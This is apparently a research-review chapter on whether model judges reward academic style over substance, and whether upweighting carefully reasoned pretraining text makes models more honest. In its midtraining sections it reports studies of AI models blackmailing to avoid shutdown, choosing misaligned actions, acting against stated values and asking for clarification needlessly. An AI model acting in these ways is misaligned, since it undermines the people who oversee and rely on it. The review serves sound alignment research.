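The evidence conflicts on whether citations sway model judges. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, asked six models to choose between two answers, then asked again after adding an invented citation to one answer. They also measured how often each model repeated its choice when nothing had changed, since models sometimes answer the same question differently. ChatGPT repeated its choice 90.6% of the time with nothing changed, but only 66.2% of the time with the citation added. For GPT-4-Turbo the figures were 85.6% and 84.6%, so the citation had almost no effect. The other four models fell in between.

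These figures include changes in either direction, so they don't show how often a citation helped the answer that contained it, but Ye and colleagues describe cases in which a judge openly favoured an answer for its fake citation. Invented web addresses had less influence than invented books and quotations.

Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024), in *Style Outweighs Substance*, found that adding references to an answer could lower its score. They appended genuine references on the same broad subject to a small open model's answers. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the model's score fell by 49%. When they instead spread five to seven more closely matched references through each answer, the score fell by 48%. The judge often called the references "unnecessary".

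The two results may be compatible. The references in Feuer and colleagues' study were real but often had little to do with the answer. Many of the questions were also practical requests to a chatbot, where a bibliography looks like padding. A judge can dislike padding and still trust a citation that appears to support a claim. A document scorer's task differs from both, because its rubric explicitly makes evidence a criterion.

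Feuer and colleagues also asked four judges to score style, correctness, completeness, safety and conciseness separately, and to give an overall verdict. Style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the verdict, compared with 0.88 for correctness. Rewriting answers in a sarcastic tone cut the score by 96%, while changing one important fact in each cut it by only 13%. The comparison is a little unfair, since sarcasm affected every sentence and the false fact affected one. But one false fact can make a document dangerous, as with the health article that tells readers to stop taking their medicine.

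Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, tested how models weigh whole passages from web pages. They gave a model a disputed question, such as whether aspartame causes cancer, with one passage arguing for "yes" and another for "no", and recorded which side its answer took. Adding scientific references, making the tone more neutral or using technical language had no effect or made a passage slightly less persuasive. Adding a sentence at the top that said the text was about the question made the passage considerably more persuasive.

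This seems to suggest that an academic manner is harmless, but the result may not apply to document scores. When Wan and colleagues asked models to rate how convincing passages were from 1 to 5, the ratings barely matched which passages had swayed the models' answers. A scorer relies on this kind of rating. The models, which included LLaMA-2 and the first version of Claude Instant, were also already old in 2024.

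Later experiments give more reason for concern. *The Silent Judge* (2025) reports that when researchers attached labels to answers, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash tended to prefer those labelled as human to those labelled as machine-written or of unknown origin. In the tests that included an "expert" label, GPT-4o preferred it to "human". GPT-4o also favoured stories labelled 2025 over those labelled 1950.

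Yin and colleagues tested newer judges by adding scholarly jargon, institutional names and invented citations to wrong answers and leaving the right answers plain. They then repeated the test with a warning about this bias in the judge's instructions. The table shows how often the judges chose the right answer, where guessing would score 50%.

| Judge | Wrong answer has invented citations | Same, with a warning | Wrong answer sounds certain, right one hesitant |
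|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.8% | 90.6% | 99.0% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 71.2% | 82.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 51.0% | 74.8% | 92.8% |

The main results table has no scores for the same answers without decoration, so we can't tell exactly how many mistakes the citations caused. But the judges answered most of the questions in the last column correctly, and those questions came from the same collection, so citations and jargon probably caused much of the drop. Gemma did no better than guessing, which matters because the annotator models that score a corpus are even smaller.

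The benefit of the warning is harder to interpret because only wrong answers had citations in this test. A judge that distrusted every citation would get a perfect score but would be useless for scoring evidence in documents.

### True and false claims with real and invented citations

To find out whether a model distrusts all citations or only invented ones, researchers need to attach both real and invented citations to both true and false claims. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026) did this in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* with AuthorityBench, a set of 220,564 prompts about general knowledge, science, law and medicine. They also tested each claim without a citation. Another model, given the correct label for each claim, judged whether the response contained a factual error.

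Invented citations increased errors about true claims in all seven models tested. Their effect on false claims varied:

| Model | Change in error rate on true claims | Errors on false claims |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +22.3 points | Fewer |
| GPT 5.4 mini | +19.6 points | Fewer |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | +15.0 points | Fewer |
| Gemma 4 31B | +10.2 points | More |
| Phi-4 Mini | +3.8 points | More |
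| Gemma 3 4B | +3.7 points | More |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | +3.2 points | About the same |

When shown an invented citation, Llama, GPT and Claude rejected more false claims but also more true ones, so they seem to have become more sceptical of claims in general. The Gemma models and Phi-4 were more likely to accept false claims. The effect of a citation therefore depends on the model, and a developer can't assume that a labelling model will accept claims too readily.

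Real citations also increased errors about true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 15.6 points. Whether an invented paper was attributed to *Nature* or to a minor journal made no consistent difference. Citations that opened a sentence with "According to" usually caused more errors than a brief author and year.

True claims with invented citations had error rates of 35% to 77% in general knowledge, higher than in the other three areas, but the general-knowledge results need particular caution. The claims came from Wikipedia and had no academic citations of their own, so Khurana and colleagues filled in the "real" ones with details of papers from other fields. A genuine chemistry paper is no better evidence for a claim about a film than an invented paper is. The comparison between real and invented citations is therefore of little use in this area.

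Khurana and colleagues also state that true claims with invented citations were the worst combination for every model. Their figures don't support this for Gemma 3 4B or DeepSeek. Gemma made errors on 24% of true claims with invented citations but on 42% of false claims with no citation. DeepSeek's error rates were 16% and 19%.

These results measure how models respond to a claim, not how they score a document. If a page supports a true statement with an invented source, a rater should accept the statement and still give the page a low score for evidence. AuthorityBench counts only mistakes about the statement.

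### Scientists, spiritual leaders and empty statements

Researchers can also remove the substance entirely, so that people rate only the presentation. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (Guan, 2026) used impressive-sounding but meaningless statements from an earlier study of 10,195 people in 24 countries. One describes the cosmos as "an interface between faith and empathy". Each statement came with the name of either a physicist or a spiritual leader, and participants rated its credibility from 1 to 7.

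The 301 people in Guan's comparison sample gave the scientist an average rating of 4.34 and the spiritual leader 3.69. Guan then tested six models in two conditions, answering as themselves and imitating these participants. In ten of the twelve cases, the model rated the spiritual leader as more credible. In the other two, it rated them almost equally.

Guan also rewrote the statements with physics terms such as "entropy" and "decoherence", which left them just as meaningless. The scientist then got the higher rating in ten of the twelve cases, mostly because ratings for the spiritual leader fell. The models seem to have given higher ratings when the vocabulary matched the speaker. A document scorer with the same tendency could favour technical language on a science page but mark it down in a personal essay. Each version had only two statements, so other wording might give different results.

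### What a quality filter preferred

The experiments so far used short answers or passages. In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, Gururangan and colleagues (2022) examined the kind of filter that developers use to choose training data. They rebuilt the quality filter OpenAI had described for GPT-3, a simple classifier that gave web pages higher scores if they resembled Wikipedia, books and a selected collection of web pages.

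The researchers ran this filter on articles from American high school newspapers. It was more likely to rate an article as high quality if the school was large and in a wealthy, educated, urban area. This alone doesn't prove the filter was wrong, because better-funded schools may produce better journalism. But its scores also didn't distinguish news sources with good records for factual accuracy from those with poor ones, and they didn't correlate with literary acclaim.

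This filter is much cruder than a language model with a detailed rubric, but the *Olmo 3* classifier also scores pages by their resemblance to chosen examples. A rubric can have the same problem if it rewards surface features, as the cue-word rule in propella-1 does. Good reasoning is different from factual accuracy, so a scorer for epistemic virtues needs its own test.

### Biases that oppose each other

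Academic writing has references and technical terms, which many judges reward, but also hedges, which judges of answers have often penalized. These effects can cancel out, so a rater could appear indifferent to academic register while making two large mistakes. If references add 0.8 points to a hollow text and needless hedges subtract 0.8, the total doesn't change. The same rater would still overrate a confident brochure with forty references and underrate a careful page with warranted doubts and no bibliography.

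The same hedge may also have opposite effects in different tasks. Someone who asks a chatbot a question wants an answer, and "I'm not sure" can look like a failure to give one. Raters using a document rubric have to judge whether the writer acknowledges uncertainty, so they may give credit for "may" and "suggests" wherever those words appear. Developers can't safely use experiments on chatbot answers to predict how a document scorer will treat hedges, so they have to test the scorer on documents with the actual rubric.

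### Separating manner from substance

A simple test varies substance and style independently. Developers take documents that people have checked and found sound, make a copy of each with a serious flaw added, and rewrite both versions in an academic style and a plain one. In the example below, two trials measured stomach pain but not whether ulcers healed. The scores are invented averages for a collection of such texts, on a scale from 1 to 5.

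| Version | Example | Mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Sound, academic | "Two randomised trials (n = 900) indicate that the preparation relieves gastric pain; neither assessed ulcer healing." | 4.5 |
| Hollow, academic | "Two randomised trials (n = 900) indicate that the preparation heals gastric ulcers." | 3.8 |
| Sound, plain | "Two trials with 900 people found that the tablets ease stomach pain. Neither checked whether ulcers healed." | 3.2 |
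| Hollow, plain | "Two trials with 900 people found that the tablets heal ulcers." | 2.1 |

Academic style raises the scores of the sound texts by 1.3 points and those of the hollow texts by 1.7, an average of 1.5. Soundness raises scores by 1.1 points in plain style and 0.7 in academic style, an average of 0.9. This rater does detect substance, but it gives manner more weight. The hollow academic texts outscore the sound plain ones, and a cut-off of 3.5 would keep the former and discard the latter. Academic style also makes flaws harder to see, since the gap between sound and hollow texts is smaller in that style.

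An ordinary validation could miss all this. Suppose a corpus has equal numbers of sound and hollow texts, and 80% of the sound ones are written in an academic manner, compared with 20% of the hollow ones. The sound texts would average 4.24 and the hollow ones 2.44. Half of this 1.8-point gap would come from manner, even though the whole gap would look like excellent evidence that raters reward substance.

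Developers should report results separately for each type of flaw. A rater that reads only the page can't tell whether it misreports what the trials measured, so even a good rater's substance score for that flaw should be close to zero. The rater should do better when the flaw is visible on the page, such as when the page claims that a cure is certain after a trial of ten people. If developers combine these cases, they can't tell whether the rater needs better instructions or access to the sources.

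Developers also have to check that the rewriting changed only the style. When Hosking and colleagues told models to sound cautious, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%, so an instruction about tone can change content too. The academic and plain versions should make the same claims, cite the same sources, express the same level of doubt and be similar in length. Developers can then test hedges separately by adding needless ones to some copies and removing warranted ones from others.

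Using different models for rewriting and rating is also safer. In Ye and colleagues' experiments, Qwen2 gave its own answers an average score of 7.64, while other models gave the same answers 6.58. The small annotator needs the same test as the model that labelled its training data, because it may reproduce that model's scores by relying on register.

### Repairs

The easiest fix is to add a warning to the rater's instructions, like the one that raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 78.8% to 90.6%. Developers can then repeat the two-by-two test to check whether the warning made the rater more discerning. If scores for hollow academic texts fall and those for sound academic texts stay the same, the warning worked. If both fall equally, the rater is just penalizing academic manner instead of rewarding it.

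Another option is to score a plain-language paraphrase of each document. With the invented scores, sound texts would then average 3.2 and hollow ones 2.1. But the paraphrase must keep the references and the exact strength of each claim. The paraphrasing model might change "certainly" to "probably" or repair a weak argument, and the document would then get credit for the model's reasoning.

Paraphrasing billions of documents would also cost far too much. Developers could instead paraphrase only the sample that the strong model labels, then train the annotator on both versions of each document with the same score. If the sample also included academic rewrites of plain documents, style would no longer help the annotator predict the score, so the annotator would be more likely to rely on other features.

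Developers could also correct the scores afterwards. Subtracting 1.5 points from academic texts in the example gives 3.0 for the sound ones and 2.3 for the hollow ones, compared with 3.2 and 2.1 for plain texts. Both sound groups now rank above both hollow groups. The size of the correction should come from rewritten pairs, because academic texts in a corpus may score higher partly for good reasons. The method also needs a reliable measure of how academic a text sounds, because real documents fall between the two styles.

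Comparing documents only within their own text type is simpler. It needs no correction in the example, because sound texts outscore hollow ones within each style. But equal quotas work badly if sound reasoning is much more common in some types than in others. Suppose 60% of papers and 10% of forum posts are sound, and a developer keeps the top 20% of each. At best, half of the chosen posts would be sound, and the developer would leave out two-thirds of the sound papers. Developers could set a different quota for each type after people have checked a sample, but manner would still influence the ranking within a type.

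None of these repairs replaces checking the sources, but they make it more likely that sound plain documents get that far.

### Who loses if nobody repairs the scores

If raters rewarded an academic manner, careful writers who don't sound academic would lose the most. A mechanic might explain on a forum how she tested the battery, ruled out the alternator and concluded that a loose cable was probably to blame. She gives evidence, considers another explanation and says how sure she is, but she cites nothing and never writes "the findings suggest". People writing in a second language and students at poorer schools could be scored too low for the same reason.

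Companies and lobby groups would gain, because they can pay people to write like scholars. Language models can now produce the same style for almost nothing, so the style will probably become an even weaker sign of careful work. A developer who applied a cut-off of 3.5 to the scores in the example would repeat the manufacturer's brochure and leave out the mechanic's post.

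## The argument that training on such text makes a model more honest

Suppose a developer has repaired the scorer as well as possible and repeats the highest-scoring documents in training. The case for expecting a more honest model rests on four premises:

1. The scores pick out honestly reasoned text.
2. Training on more of this text makes the model likelier to write that way.
3. The tendency carries over to the assistant that the model later plays.
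4. The tendency survives post-training.

Each premise matters only if the earlier ones hold, so moderate doubts about each one add up quickly. If each had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be about 24%.

### Do the scores find honest text?

The experiments on raters partly support this premise, because strong models usually recognized invented citations but the smallest judge model did not. A scorer that reads only the document's text also passes many academic documents with little substance, so the premise is most plausible when the developer pays for source checks.

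### Guessing who the author is

More careful text in training should make a base model write carefully more often, because the model learns to continue a document in the way its author probably would. Imagine a corpus with only two kinds of author, careful and careless. An ideal predictor that had read the opening of a document would work out the odds that its author was careful like this:

odds after reading = odds in the corpus × P(opening | careful) ÷ P(opening | careless)

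If careful authors write 2% of the corpus, and an opening is ten times as likely to come from one of them, the chance that its author is careful is 17%. If upweighting raises their share to 7.6%, as in the example of a million documents, that chance rises to 45%. For an opening that is a thousand times as likely to come from a careful author, the same upweighting raises the chance only from 95% to 99%. Upweighting therefore makes the most difference when the text so far reveals little about its author.

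*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) proposes that models tell truth from falsehood by inferring what kind of author wrote a text. No author is right about everything, but truthful authors may share features, such as a formal style and agreement on certain facts. A model could learn to group these authors into a "truthful persona" and then write as that persona would, even on subjects where it had seen little text from them.

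Joshi and colleagues tested this on Alpaca, an early chatbot, with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They first trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal numbers, to predict from the question alone whether Alpaca's answer would be truthful. Its best F1 score was about 0.65, which is better than guessing but far from reliable.

They then fine-tuned Alpaca, training it further on a small set of examples. They used true answers to TruthfulQA questions for some versions, false answers for others, and ordinary trivia for the rest. The test questions were factually unrelated to the training questions.

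| Fine-tuning | Truthful on unseen TruthfulQA questions | Truthful on a separate set of misconceptions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39% | 54% |
| True answers | 74% | 59% |
| False answers | 10% | 31% |
| Ordinary trivia | 24% | 45% |

The jump from 39% to 74% is weaker evidence that truthfulness generalises than it looks, because many TruthfulQA questions contain a false assumption and a model can improve by learning to answer "no", as Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. On the separate questions, training on true answers raised the score by only five points, well within the margin of error. Training on false answers did lower it substantially, so some general tendency seems to have transferred. All the training examples were questions and answers, so the experiment is a better test of post-training than of learning from web documents.

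In a third experiment, Joshi and colleagues tested what the training data must contain by training small models from scratch on sums by simulated authors. Each of the four arithmetic symbols had a true and a false meaning, so one author might combine 3 and 2 to get 5 while another got 1. In one version of the data, two authors were usually right about all four symbols and a third was usually wrong about them all. In the other, each of these authors was right about only two symbols, with little overlap.

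The models also had to predict how new authors would use the fourth symbol, given how they had used the other three. When the training data contained a consistently truthful group, the models predicted that a new author who had been right three times would be right again. Without such a group, they predicted that this author would be wrong, apparently because the most similar author in the training data was wrong about the fourth symbol.

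If the same holds for language, the epistemic virtues need to appear together in the same documents. A model is unlikely to connect good citation with fair treatment of opponents if it sees each in different documents. The rubric for the three virtues takes the lowest of the three scores, which favours documents that combine them.

The main objection is that the shared features may be superficial. Joshi and colleagues showed that models can find features that group truthful authors together, but they didn't identify those features or rule out that they are spurious. If the feature is formality, the antacid manufacturer's brochure belongs to the same group as the medical journalist's article. A model that learns to write like that group may learn only the wording.

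### Learning which sources to trust

Upweighting might also affect which claims a model accepts. In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned a model with 2.8 billion parameters in two stages. In the first stage, they trained it on questions and answers about famous people, with names replaced by random aliases, and on definitions that linked an alias to a name, such as "xyz Cleopatra". Each definition began with one of two random strings, which represented its source. The answers always agreed with definitions from one source and always contradicted those from the other.

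In the second stage, the model read definitions of new aliases from both sources, with no questions or answers. It then answered questions about them better if the definitions had come from the reliable source. The strings were meaningless, so the model must have learned the difference in the first stage. The effect was small but statistically significant. It was first noticeable in models with a billion parameters and was stronger in larger ones.

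A model that learns this way from ordinary web text might absorb more from pages that resemble ones it has found useful for predicting other pages. Careful writing could become a sign of such a page. But the experiment used toy data, and there is no explanation for why the model, when asked directly which name an alias stood for, did better on definitions from a new source than on those from the reliable one.

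"Reliable" also meant consistent with the rest of the training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that a model could therefore come to trust conspiracy theories and common misunderstandings if enough other text seems to support them. In 1975, the claim that acid causes stomach ulcers would have matched most other text on the subject.

Later research found that the apparent credibility of a document's source had no strong effect on how deeply a model believed its claims. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on 40,000 machine-written documents that supported a false claim, such as that cakes usually bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. Models trained this way often used the false claims in practical tasks, such as writing code for a smart oven, and defended them in debate. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened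 belief somewhat, which suggests that academic register may matter more than the source.

Even if models learn which sources to trust, this would mainly make them more accurate rather than more honest, because a model can learn accurate information and still misreport it.

### Rewarding better continuations

*Self-Improving Training & Thinking* (Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues at Meta, 2026) describes self-improving pretraining, which more directly changes what a base model learns to write. The method splits each document into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow. A stronger, fully trained model writes an improved version of those tokens. It then judges the original, the improved version and the base model's own attempts on quality, safety and factual accuracy, and training pushes the base model towards the best of them.

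They applied this to a 1.4-billion-parameter model that had already been through ordinary pretraining. Factuality improved by 36.2% and safety by 18.5% compared with further standard pretraining. These are relative gains, so a factuality score of 40 would become about 54.

The result supports the premise that better training text changes how a base model writes. But the method rewrites the text and rewards good attempts, while repeating good documents does neither. The method also keeps the original opening, even if it is unsafe or badly written, so the model practises recovering from it. Repeated documents offer little of this practice because they mostly show careful authors continuing their own careful openings. People often ask chatbots careless or loaded questions, and an honest assistant has to answer those well too.

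### From careful authors to an honest assistant

A base model that can write like the medical journalist won't necessarily do so when it plays an assistant. Tice and colleagues ran the closest large test of whether training documents can shape how the assistant behaves. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens, and for one model they added machine-written documents that made up about 1% of the text. In these documents, AI systems were tempted to do things such as deceive people or seek power, but behaved well and explained why.

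The test consisted of 4,174 short scenarios, each with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. Misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on the scenarios that had inspired the added documents, and from 40% to 6% on 1,503 other scenarios for which the researchers had written no documents.

This is only indirect evidence about careful human writing. The documents described AI systems, so the model could apply what it had read directly to its own role as an AI assistant. An article on ulcers gives a model no information about how assistants behave, so it would help only if the model treated the assistant as the same kind of author as the journalist who wrote it.

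Anthropic's research suggests that this is a real obstacle. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model behaved better in a sabotage scenario when the AI character was called Claude than when it had another name. After further training, models also gave different answers when asked what Claude believed and what they themselves believed. Good behaviour seems to become attached to a particular character, so what a model learns from careful human authors may not carry over to its own character.

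The same research also provides the best support for the premise that documents can change an assistant. Anthropic's constitution for Claude sets out the character and values the company wants the model to have. Kutasov and colleagues trained a base model on machine-written documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems behaving admirably. In fictional scenarios where the model could blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, the blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail.

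Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model on reasons as well as actions reduced misbehavior more than training on actions alone. They fine-tuned a model on about 10,000 conversations in which an assistant turned down chances to misbehave, and the model's rate of misaligned choices fell only from 22% to 15%. When the assistant in the training examples also reasoned about its values, the rate fell to about 3%. Examples in which the assistant gave thoughtful advice to users with ethical dilemmas worked equally well and needed far less text. This is encouraging for training on documents that include reasoning, although the reasoning in this study was about ethics, not about what the evidence supports.

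Model Spec Midtraining, a method that Chloe Li and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses the same idea. A model spec is a document that sets out how a developer wants a model to behave. The method trains a model on documents about the spec before training it on example conversations, so that it interprets the examples in light of the spec. According to Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits*, Li and colleagues showed that such documents can shape how a model generalises from its examples, and that giving reasons as well as behaviours can help. A developer could try something similar for honesty by adding documents in which an assistant weighs evidence as a good journalist would. These would connect the virtue to the assistant, but the developer would have to write them instead of selecting existing text.

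OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (2026) presents the most serious evidence against this premise. The researchers used documents from Tice and colleagues to train a model about the size of o4-mini. One version was trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI systems, another on the same number about badly behaved ones, and a third on neither. All three then received the same reasoning training.

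On multiple-choice scenarios like those in the original test, the three versions ranked in the expected order, but the differences were smaller. On most of the chat tests, which were less like the documents, the version trained on text about good AI systems and the one trained on text about bad ones scored about the same. One of these tests measures deception in situations drawn from real ChatGPT conversations, which comes close to measuring honesty. On another, which covers concern for human well-being, the version trained on text about bad AI systems did better. When the models carried out tasks as agents, their average scores didn't differ significantly.

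Both sets of documents sometimes improved behaviour, so OpenAI suggests that they may have worked by making the subject of alignment more prominent to the model. Imitation wouldn't explain why documents about bad behaviour helped. Tice and colleagues similarly found that, after post-training, their model trained on documents about misbehaving AI systems chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained without added documents.

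A commenter on the forum LessWrong guessed that much of the effect Tice and colleagues originally found came from test questions that closely resembled the training documents. OpenAI's results fit this guess. This weakens the argument for training on text that shows epistemic virtues, because an article about ulcers or speed limits resembles a chatbot conversation much less than a story about an AI system does. But OpenAI describes its experiments as preliminary and notes that other kinds of documents, or more documents, might work better.

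### What survives post-training

Tice and colleagues put all their models through the same post-training, which included about two million conversations. With a system prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI systems made misaligned choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training worked almost as well as including them throughout. A developer could therefore try upweighting documents in midtraining without repeating all of pretraining.

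This experiment has limitations. The test questions were simple choices between two actions, the models were much less capable than the best available, and the researchers had the budget for only one training run of each kind. They also left out reinforcement learning for reasoning, a common stage of post-training that rewards a model for reaching correct answers.

The benefits of Kutasov and colleagues' documents lasted through reinforcement learning, but the training tasks they chose rewarded harmless behaviour, so this stage pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI's tasks were mostly mathematics, coding and reasoning, with no safety training, and the effects tended to fade. The two results are compatible if a tendency learned from documents weakens unless later training reinforces it.

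Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026), in *Alignment midtraining for animals*, found that even unrelated training can remove the effect of earlier training. They trained a model with 8 billion parameters on about 3,000 machine-written documents that linked AI assistants with compassion for animals. It scored 77% on a test of compassionate reasoning, compared with 40% for a model trained on questions and answers with a similar message. The advantage disappeared after 5,000 ordinary training examples unrelated to animals. The experiment was small, and the documents contained far more text than the questions and answers, so the initial gap may exaggerate the benefit of documents.

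*Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* examines what happens when later training contradicts the documents. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a world in which AI clerks assign crews to trading voyages. They trained a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow a charter, a set of rules for sharing out the work fairly. The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which the crew the charter favoured was also the cheapest. In new cases where the charter favoured one crew but another was cheaper, the model followed the charter 90% of the time.

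The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples (2%) with cases in which the clerk chose the cheaper crew against the charter. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described the charter accurately and endorsed it about as often as before, so its statements about its values no longer matched its choices.

The result is striking, but the 2% figure is slightly misleading because the other 98% of the examples fitted both the charter and the price. All the examples that distinguished the two therefore favoured price, whereas real post-training would contain evidence on both sides. Baines and colleagues also tried a mixture in which 10% of examples favoured the charter and 10% favoured price, and the preference learned from the documents still weakened.

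Post-training for an assistant is likely to contain examples that conflict with epistemic virtues. Hosking and colleagues found that crowdworkers tend to give assertive answers higher ratings. If developers train on ratings like these, far more than 2% of the examples may reward a model for sounding surer than it should. The model's tendency to state doubt accurately would then have to persist through training that directly rewards the opposite.

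Baines and colleagues also tested whether a model would follow rules it had read about but never practised. The charter had seven rules, but the example tasks required only five. The documents raised the rate at which the model followed the other two from 19% to 53%. In a smaller model, the rate rose only from 26% to 37%. When the researchers removed demonstrations of these two rules from the documents and left only descriptions, the benefit shrank further. In a second setting, built around an invented programming language, models followed unpractised rules less often after fine-tuning than before.

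The finding about demonstrations somewhat supports scoring human text, because a carefully argued article demonstrates good reasoning, while a document saying that an assistant values evidence only describes it. But the demonstrations in the experiment showed clerks doing the same task the model would later do, and a newspaper article is less similar to a chatbot's work.

Baines and colleagues conclude that there isn't enough public evidence to say with confidence that midtraining solves the core difficulties of aligning powerful AI. They note that they used few model families, usually ran each experiment once, and relied mainly on one simple setting. They also expect AI companies to have more effective methods than the ones they could copy from public sources.

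### How close these experiments come

None of these experiments gave extra weight to human-written documents for citing evidence, expressing doubt accurately or treating opposing views fairly. Tice and colleagues, Kutasov and colleagues, and the others wrote new documents, nearly all about how AI systems behave. Wettig and colleagues selected human text by score, but they scored it for qualities such as educational value and measured the results by benchmarks and prediction error. The argument for selecting text by epistemic virtues therefore combines evidence that selecting documents changes a model with evidence that training on other kinds of documents changes how an assistant behaves.

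A direct test would train one model on extra copies of high-scoring documents and another on extra copies of similar documents with ordinary scores, then give both the same post-training. *The MASK Benchmark* could measure whether the models contradict their own beliefs, and a separate test could check whether their stated confidence matches their accuracy. Since Tice and colleagues found that adding documents late in training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout, the first version of the test could add them only during midtraining.

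*Alignment pretraining could backfire*, a speculative LessWrong post, argues that a capable model could recognise machine-written documents as fabricated and learn to mistrust the developers who produced them. Using existing human text might avoid this problem. One commenter asked about giving extra weight to real documents instead of fabricating new ones, but suspected that there weren't enough that would make a model more cooperative.

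Well-reasoned human writing is probably less scarce than text about well-behaved AI systems. If only one in a thousand of the 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents behind *Olmo 3* were well reasoned, there would still be 9.7 million of them, compared with the roughly 7.5 million documents about well-behaved AI systems that Tice and colleagues generated. A scorer that can find the well-reasoned documents may be harder to obtain than the documents themselves.

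### The price in ability, breadth and plain speech

Adding documents to make a model behave better can make it less capable. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, the average score on seven benchmarks fell from 49% to 45% when the documents appeared throughout training, and to 47% when they appeared only near the end. The model that saw them throughout also dropped from 66% to 55% on a test of everyday physical reasoning. Each kind of model was trained only once, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Google DeepMind reports weeks of severe capability losses while trying midtraining on Gemini 3 Flash, although its later versions showed little change.

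Selecting human-written text for its educational value improved benchmark scores in experiments by Wettig and colleagues. But documents that weigh evidence well may be less useful for learning facts or code than documents that explain them, so a developer can't assume that selecting them will also raise scores.

When the amount of training is fixed, repeating some documents also means that the model sees less of the others. In the example of a million documents, it would see about 14% less of the text that was neither sound nor hollow academic writing, including recipes, jokes, fiction and casual conversation. The benchmarks Tice and colleagues used wouldn't show whether a model had become worse at humour or dialect.

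Careless writing also has some value, because a model can't learn to distinguish careful authors from careless ones if its training data contains few careless ones. Tice and colleagues cite research in which some exposure to toxic text led to safer models. This is another reason to repeat good documents and keep most of the rest.

The risk to plain speech is easier to demonstrate. Google DeepMind wanted Gemini to ask for clarification when a request was unclear, so the team fine-tuned it on conversations in which it did. Each example was reasonable by itself, but the model learned to ask for clarification all the time, even when asked "What is 1+1?" The team suspects that midtraining documents can cause the same problem. If every document shows a trait where it is appropriate, the simplest pattern for a model to learn is to show it everywhere.

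Upweighted documents could teach a model to hedge, cite and consider objections even when a question doesn't call for it. A model asked whether smoking causes lung cancer should answer "yes", without surveying dissenting views. A scorer that counts hedges would increase this risk, while one that measures calibration would reduce it.

Developers can also look for such patterns before training. Google DeepMind had a language model read batches of examples and list recurring habits, then merged the lists and counted how often each habit appeared. One common habit was to open by sympathising with the user's feelings. When the team removed these examples and retrained the model, the share of its answers that opened this way fell from 26% to 20%. The same check could show whether nearly all high-scoring documents hedge their conclusions or end with a paragraph on what critics say.

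## Whether models learn the judgement or only the wording

An honest model's hedges have to express its own doubt. Training on careful text teaches a model to hedge where careful writers had doubts, which may have little to do with where the model is likely to be wrong. This problem would remain even if a scorer selected only honest documents and the habits they taught survived all later training.

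### Whose doubt a hedge expresses

Next-word training pushes a model to hedge a claim as often as writers would in the same context, but honesty requires it to hedge according to how likely it is to get the claim wrong. The two agree only where writers tend to doubt the same facts that the model has learned badly.

| | Model has learned the fact well | Model has learned the fact badly |
|---|---|---|
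| Writers state it flatly | Warranted confidence: the capital of France | Unwarranted confidence: a rare drug's half-life |
| Writers hedge it | Needless doubt: whether bacteria cause ulcers, in articles from 1975 | Warranted doubt: who will win the next election |

The right level of confidence for a person is probably right for a model fairly often, since many questions that are hard for people are hard for models too. But people and models lack different information, so a model that copies people's confidence can end up too sure or not sure enough.

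### An old article and a specialist

A corpus might contain 100 careful articles from the 1970s that call a bacterial cause of ulcers possible but unproven, and 300 recent pages that state it as fact. If a question doesn't indicate a date, a model that copied these proportions would hedge 25% of the time. A scorer might well rate the old articles higher, because they cite trials and weigh both sides. Including each old article five times would raise the hedging rate to 500 in 800, or 62.5%. The model was also trained on the recent pages, so its information supports a flat statement, and the extra hedging makes it less honest.

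Adding a publication date to each document would help, because the model could then learn that the doubt belongs to the 1970s. But many web pages have no reliable date.

Suppose a pharmacologist writes that a rare drug has a half-life (the time the body takes to clear half of it) of 14 hours. She measured it herself, so she has no reason to hedge. The figure appears nowhere else in the corpus. The model learns from thousands of similar papers that specialists state half-lives flatly, but one mention may not be enough for it to learn the number. If it gives 14 hours a probability of 40%, 9 hours 35% and 20 hours 25%, its answers will give the half-life as flatly as she did and be wrong 60% of the time.

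A post on the Alignment Forum, *behavior cloning is miscalibrated*, explains why this happens. Behaviour cloning means training a model to copy what people did. What a writer says depends on something she knows, *k*, which the model can't observe. The model therefore learns an average over its guesses about *k*:

P(text) = Σ P(text | *k*) × P(*k*)

Drawing a sentence from this distribution means picking a value of *k* at random, weighted by the probability the model gives each value, and then writing as confidently as someone who had observed it. According to the post, even superhuman models would have this problem if they learned by copying, because copying never rewards calibration.

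The model's probabilities may still be sound. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's measurements showing that GPT-4's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated after pretraining. In the drug example, 40% may be the right probability for 14 hours, and the only fault may be that the model stated the answer without hedging.

A model could in principle learn from careful text that people hedge when they lack information, and then hedge when it lacks information itself. This would be more useful than learning only the wording. Next-word training neither requires this nor rules it out, so only experiments can show whether it happens.

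### Certainty phrases that lower accuracy

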